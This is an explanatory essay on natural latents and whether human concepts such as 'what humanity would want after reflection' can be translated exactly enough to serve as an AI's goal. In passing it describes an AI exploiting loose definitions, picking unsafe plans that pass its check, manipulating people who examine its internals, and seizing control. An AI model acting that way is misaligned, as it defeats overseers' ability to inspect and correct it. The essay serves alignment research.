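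The third possible set of observables is the simulation's outputs, which matter most for CEV. If the simulation runs exactly once, there is only one observable, and the conditions rule out very little. Mediation holds automatically because there is no other observable for the output to be related to. Redundancy holds for any latent that can be calculated from the output. That includes the whole output, but also a constant latent, from which nobody could work out the output. The theorem that natural latents are equivalent requires at least two observables.

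We can imagine many runs of the simulation, each starting from a slightly different state. Moving a few molecules of air would change the weather within weeks, and the weather affects when people meet and which children they conceive. After a century, the runs would contain different people. If those people still reached the same conclusions, what humanity wants on reflection would be close to a natural latent over the runs. We could learn it from any one output, and the remaining differences between outputs would be accidents of each run's history.

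Suppose the question has two possible verdicts, each equally likely to be the one humanity favours, and each run independently reaches the favoured verdict with some fixed probability. If that probability is 99 per cent, one output leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which verdict is favoured. If it is 60 per cent, one output leaves 0.97 bits, so it gives almost no information. The favoured verdict would then be natural over large batches of runs but not over single runs, like the loading of a die. But Bushnaq's proposal uses the result of one process, which in this case would be the unfavoured verdict 40 per cent of the time.

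Nobody can find out which of these cases is real, because nobody can run the simulation. This is also a problem for Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which assumes that the two minds already agree in their predictions. People and AI systems can come to agree about text or photographs because both have seen many examples, but they have no outputs of the simulation to learn from. Two researchers could expect opposite verdicts from the copied Earth, and no observation would correct either of them.

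Imagining a mind with unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem. If it knew the initial state and the laws, and the simulation involved no chance, it could calculate the output exactly. Every latent about the output would then have zero entropy, and the conditions would hold trivially. The interesting uncertainty is that of a mind that knows which computation it means but can't finish it. The definition of a natural latent rests on ordinary probability theory, which treats such a mind as if it already knew the answer.

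Smaller processes could provide some evidence. Researchers could give the same moral question to many groups of people, keep the groups from communicating, and compare their conclusions after a day, a month and a year. If the answers converged over time, both in groups that kept the same members and in groups that replaced them and passed on notes, that would resemble the series of smoother and smoother slopes. If the groups settled on different answers, or if the answers depended on how the groups got their extra time, then "what Earth would want after reflection" would probably need a more exact definition before it referred to one thing.

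## Whether a loose description is exact enough for an AI to act on

A misunderstanding between two people about the idealised simulation has little effect, because neither will act on it. An AI whose goal was to carry out the simulation's verdict would act on every detail of the description, including details nobody had thought about. Leake raised this objection when Bushnaq proposed to specify the simulation with an English sentence and some faulty code. She wants the definition to be fully formal because, she argued, an informal one leaves a powerful AI free to settle on whichever values make its job easiest.

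Bushnaq answered that a loose description is nearly as good as a formal one if we add that it refers to a natural concept. He thought the remaining difference would be too small to cause problems under almost any amount of optimisation, meaning a search for the action that scores highest on a goal. Many processes fit the words "Earth thinks until it knows what it wants". If only one of them is natural, the description only has to distinguish it from other natural concepts, just as someone pointing at a glass only has to distinguish one drink from the others on the menu.

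The dispute therefore depends partly on whether natural abstractions come in discrete steps, as Wentworth claims. If they vary smoothly instead, the AI can choose from many slightly different and slightly easier versions of the concept, which it couldn't do if they were discrete.

Small differences matter a lot to a system that searches, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the AI's version of "a plan that the simulated people would accept" differs from the researchers' version on one plan in a thousand. That is only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty per plan, and nobody would notice it in conversation. Now suppose the AI considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are acceptable, and its 1,000 mistakes are all bad plans that it accepts. It then picks the cheapest plan that passes. If its mistakes are unrelated to cost, it picks a bad plan one time in eleven. If the bad plans are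 the cheapest because they leave out safeguards, it picks a bad one every time. The error bounds in Wentworth and Lorell are averages over the cases that the two minds expect, so they don't rule this out.

A formal definition means the same thing to every reader, but if its writers make a mistake, the AI will follow the mistake exactly. Leake argued that people had barely tried to write such definitions by hand and could make reasonable progress. She was more open to having present-day AIs help write a formal version of QACI, which researchers would then give to a much stronger system.

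### Finding the concept inside the AI

Bushnaq's plan is to find the concept inside the AI and direct the AI's values at it. This answers part of Leake's objection, because the researchers would choose the interpretation. But the plan works only if the AI has formed the concept, and the researchers can recognise it and turn the AI's representation of it into a goal.

Leake thought the timing would be very difficult. If researchers look for the concept too early, the AI won't have formed it yet. If they look too late, the AI may already have taken control or arranged its internals to manipulate whoever examines them. She doubted there would be a safe period in between. The alternative is an AI powerful enough to have the concept but that still lets people study and correct it, a property called corrigibility.

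She also considered giving the loose description to a weaker AI and telling a stronger one to do what the weaker one says. She thought this would either leave the stronger AI as free as before or require it to be corrigible. She asked why researchers who could make it corrigible wouldn't have it assist people directly and set QACI aside, at least at first. That seems right as a first step, although people's instructions would still contain the mistakes that long reflection is meant to remove.

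### Equivalent concepts that make different goals

If the researchers find the concept, and it is a natural latent for both them and the AI, the translation theorem implies that each side's version can be computed from the other's. This is enough for communication, but the concept may not be exact enough to serve as the AI's goal.

One of the two bakers measures an oven's heat in degrees, and the other in the seconds a pinch of flour takes to brown. Each number determines the other. Suppose they have to choose between two ways of heating a pair of ovens, and both want the ovens to be as hot as possible on average. The browning times are invented.

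| Plan | Degrees | Average | Seconds to brown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ovens the same | 200 and 200 | 200 | 30 and 30 | 30 |
| One cooler, one hotter | 160 and 250 | 205 | 60 and 18 | 39 |

The baker who averages degrees prefers the second plan. The baker who averages seconds prefers the first, because a shorter time means a hotter oven. They have the same information about each oven and would both say they want the same thing. The theorem preserves the information in a concept but not its scale, and any goal that averages over uncertain outcomes depends on a scale. QACI's formula, for example, averages an action's scores across different hypotheses.

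Latents that agree about everything anyone has observed can also differ in unfamiliar situations, as one commenter warned Bushnaq. One mind might use "person" to mean a living human body that thinks, and another might use it to mean the thinking, whatever carries it out. Every person that anyone has met fits both concepts. The copied Earth contains computations but no living bodies, so only the second concept fits its inhabitants. An AI with the first concept could conclude that there is nobody in the simulation to ask. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the observables that the two minds make the same predictions about.

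### Which errors the theorem tolerates

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, and would be of little use otherwise. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how easily the exact conditions fail. Suppose two people each see a yes-or-no signal and the signals always match. Each person can work out the shared value with certainty, so they have one bit in common. Now suppose that one per cent of the time a fresh coin toss replaces the second signal. The signals still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative value remains that both people can work out with certainty.

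Even approximate natural latents have limits. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls the part of a concept that one view can't supply and the other could the remainder. For any latent Λ and any two views X₁ and X₂, the two remainders r₁ and r₂ satisfy

r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The first term on the right is the information that the concept contains about both views together. The second is the information the views share, and the third is the mediation error. For example, if two signals match 90 per cent of the time, they share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that fully explains the match contains 0.873 bits. The remainders therefore add up to 0.342 bits.

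The bias of a die also has a remainder. When two people each see a long run of rolls, mediation is exact, but adding the second run to the first doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate. This gives half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. "Approximate natural latents have exact prices" concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept will have a remainder relative to ours, and asks how large that remainder is for the concepts people care about.

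The size of a remainder in bits doesn't determine how much it matters. If a die shows a six a quarter of the time, 10,000 rolls give an estimate with a typical error of 0.0043, and 20,000 rolls reduce it to 0.0031. That improvement is worth about half a bit, which a gambler could safely ignore. The AI choosing the cheapest plan couldn't ignore an error even a fraction of that size.

The theorem is much stricter about predictions, since it requires the two minds to give exactly the same probabilities to the two observables, though they can disagree about everything else. A capable AI would presumably predict many things better than people do, so this will rarely hold exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that minds with nearly the same predictions don't always have nearly the same natural latents, at least on the usual measure of how close two sets of predictions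 are.

In a scaled-down version of its example, a cable carries a message of 1,000 random bits. X₁ is the message sent and X₂ is what arrives. An optimistic engineer is almost certain that the cable works, which would make X₂ a copy of X₁. A pessimistic engineer is almost certain that it is broken and delivers random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

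- For the optimist, the message itself is a natural latent. Mediation is exact, and the redundancy error is about 1,000 bits times one in a million, or 0.001 bits.
- For the pessimist, a constant latent that contains no information is natural. Redundancy is exact, and the mediation error is also about 0.001 bits.

The standard measure of how much their predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average evidence an observation would give for one person's predictions over the other's if the first person were right. Here it is about 20 bits in either direction, yet one engineer's natural latent contains 1,000 bits and the other's contains none. The original example uses a million-bit message and a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, but the divergence is only about 50 bits. Longer messages and smaller probabilities can make the gap between the two latents arbitrarily large relative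 to the divergence, while the errors shrink towards zero.

Several readers doubted that this matters in practice. One pointed out that a short paper about a decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist thinks about the whole brain, so it may be right for a few bits of evidence to change someone's concepts. Another suggested that a realistic mind would keep a separate model for each incompatible theory and try to find out which was correct, rather than form one latent from a mixture of them. Both engineers would then have the concept of a message that gets through, and could discuss it while disagreeing about whether the cable works.

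This is a good reply when a test is possible. If the engineers sent one message and it arrived intact, the pessimist's odds would shift by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than enough to change their mind. But nobody will ever see an output of the idealised simulation. One researcher might be nearly sure that long reflection brings different runs to the same conclusions, while another is nearly sure that the conclusions depend on accidents. The natural latent over two runs would contain what humanity wants under the first researcher's beliefs and be almost empty under the second's.

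"Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures" suggests some ways around the problem. Researchers could measure closeness differently, assume that both minds look for latents in one true distribution, or require a particular natural latent, built by redrawing each observable at random from its probabilities given the others. In the million-bit example, the two latents built this way still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the observables differs by only about 100 bits on average. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for latents of this kind, but calls it mediocre because it weakens as the number of observables grows.

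In the discussion after the 2025 paper appeared, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their theorem still isn't robust to approximate agreement in predictions. They pointed to the version for Solomonoff inductors as a partial workaround. Another reader objected that this version assumes both reasoners observe exactly the same data, as the customer and the bartender did with the glasses. A theorem that needed only approximate agreement would be very useful, since even a much more intelligent AI would then need some mapping to human concepts wherever its predictions weren't much better than people's.

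### The withdrawn proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a result that if a natural latent of the looser, stochastic kind exists, one of the stricter, deterministic kind should exist too. A reader illustrated the stochastic kind with the temperature of a room, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature. But if both appear at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the room's temperature by looking at the person's skin. The deterministic latent would then be whether the room is colder than the temperature at which the signs appear, which someone could work out from either sign.

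Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample to one step of the proof, but later tests suggested that the result was still true. Harwood reported in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that in a family of numerical examples, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the total error of the best stochastic one. He also showed that some deterministic latent always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X). The latent can copy X or Y if they are closely related, or be a constant if they are nearly independent.

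*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* contains the original proof and now has a note confirming that nobody could repair the invalid step. The note also announces a new proof, which appeared a year later, in August 2026. If the new proof is sound, a concept that is natural only in the looser sense has a coarser version that people and an AI could translate reliably, though they would still need to agree exactly in their predictions.

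### Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky

The discussion so far has assumed that an AI's concepts are close enough to human ones for the errors to be worth measuring. Yudkowsky expects them to be far more alien. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of their disagreement about AI to this difference, and concludes that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gives about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is right.

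Wentworth thinks that if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, or only an extremely long one, the AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words meant. An AI that wanted to keep humans alive would have its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fitted that concept but needed fewer resources. In that case Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent chance of disaster reasonable. If natural abstraction basically works, most technical approaches to alignment become possible again, including some version of Bushnaq's.

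In his reply, Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours more in some areas than in others. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that has them. One example is "easy to understand", which depends partly on who is doing the understanding. An AI that never experiences effort might have no such category, though Yudkowsky thinks this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

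Other participants questioned how much this distinction matters. One argued that an outsider could learn what an alien species found easy to understand from facts about the aliens, without sharing their way of thinking. This seems right, but the outsider would need many observations of the aliens and a way to tell which facts matter. Even concepts that seem objective can depend on who is judging. Someone had offered "marriage" as a concept that isn't reflective. Another participant would say that a couple had been married even after an annulment and a divorce, but pointed out that a Catholic priest might say they never had been.

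Under Yudkowsky's distinction, the state of the Earth at one moment is one of the concepts an AI is most likely to share. The phrase "until they have worked out what they want" describes a much more reflective concept, because it depends on when a human mind considers a question settled.

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue the intended goal, even if the AI contains a good match for that goal. He guesses that this separate concern accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree much about this concern, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to work reliably either.

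### Judgements that nobody is there to make

As an extreme case, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model includes every particle of every human, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a human. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* likewise accepts that two ontologies could in principle have no faithful mapping between them, though it doesn't expect this in practice.

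One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post thought an AI like this could still serve people well. If it were asked to improve a company in a way that people would accept after a lot of thought, it could work out what they counted as "the company" and as "accepting" by predicting what they would say.

Another participant replied that this works only while a human overseer is available to answer. The AI can then treat "would a human accept this?" as a prediction about a physical system, and the overseer's reaction shows whether the prediction was right. Without an overseer, the question has to refer to something inside the AI's model, which may be quite different from what people mean.

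Suppose researchers train the AI to match a philosopher's spoken judgements. It could succeed by predicting what the philosopher thinks, or by predicting how the air will vibrate in one part of the philosopher's office. Both methods give the same answers during training. But once the philosopher goes home, the only sound in the office is the ventilation, and an AI that had learned the second method would treat that noise as the judgements it should match.

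The usual remedy is to test the AI on cases it hasn't seen, such as the same philosopher in a different office, which would expose the mistake about the air. A third participant thought it should be possible to always have a human present. But people can't judge every output of a widely used system, and some plans are too complicated for them to judge. Researchers can't test what the AI does when nobody can check it, because the test would require checking it.

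The idealised simulation is the extreme case, because every judgement its people make is counterfactual. An absent philosopher can come back and say what they think of a plan, but the people on the copied Earth never can, so researchers have no verdicts to train the AI on or test it against.

The simulation is better defined than the absent philosopher's opinion in one respect, because it starts from a physical state. An AI that thought in quantum fields could easily represent that state and run it forward, but it would then struggle to find an answer in the fields. QACI's signed file helps because a formula can specify a pattern of bits without using the human concept of an answer.

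### Understanding a concept without adopting it

An AI that predicts people well may have to learn their concepts anyway. A participant in the discussion of "My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky" argued that human values affect what people do, so a mind that predicts people efficiently should represent those values fairly explicitly. The participant also expected, with less confidence, that such an AI would represent what people would come to value after more reflection. Someone who watches a younger cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will care about later, and that guess helps predict the cousin's choices. Similarly, a teacher who knows the right answer to a maths problem can better predict students' mistakes.

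A critic replied that what people say they value often differs from what they pursue, and that neither extends coherently to circumstances very unlike today's. The first participant answered that professed values still help to predict what people say and do. That is a good reason to expect an AI to represent them, but it doesn't answer the critic's second point. Unlike the maths problem, the question of what humanity would want after ten thousand years may have no single right answer. If so, an AI could understand everything people mean by the question and still have no definite goal.

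The participant who made the argument about prediction also saw little reason to expect an AI to adopt the values it had learned to represent. A con artist may understand better than anyone what a lonely pensioner wants, and use that knowledge to take the pensioner's savings. Similarly, an AI might predict the copied Earth's conclusions as well as any mind could while pursuing some other goal.

Wentworth mentions "retargeting the search" as one technique that might close this gap. If an AI turns out to contain a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal, researchers would locate that process and point it at a concept they had found elsewhere in the AI. This is close to what Bushnaq proposes, and it would keep the AI from choosing its own interpretation of an English sentence. But the AI would pursue whatever concept the researchers had located, and if that concept left something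 open, such as when the simulation should stop, the AI would have to settle it.
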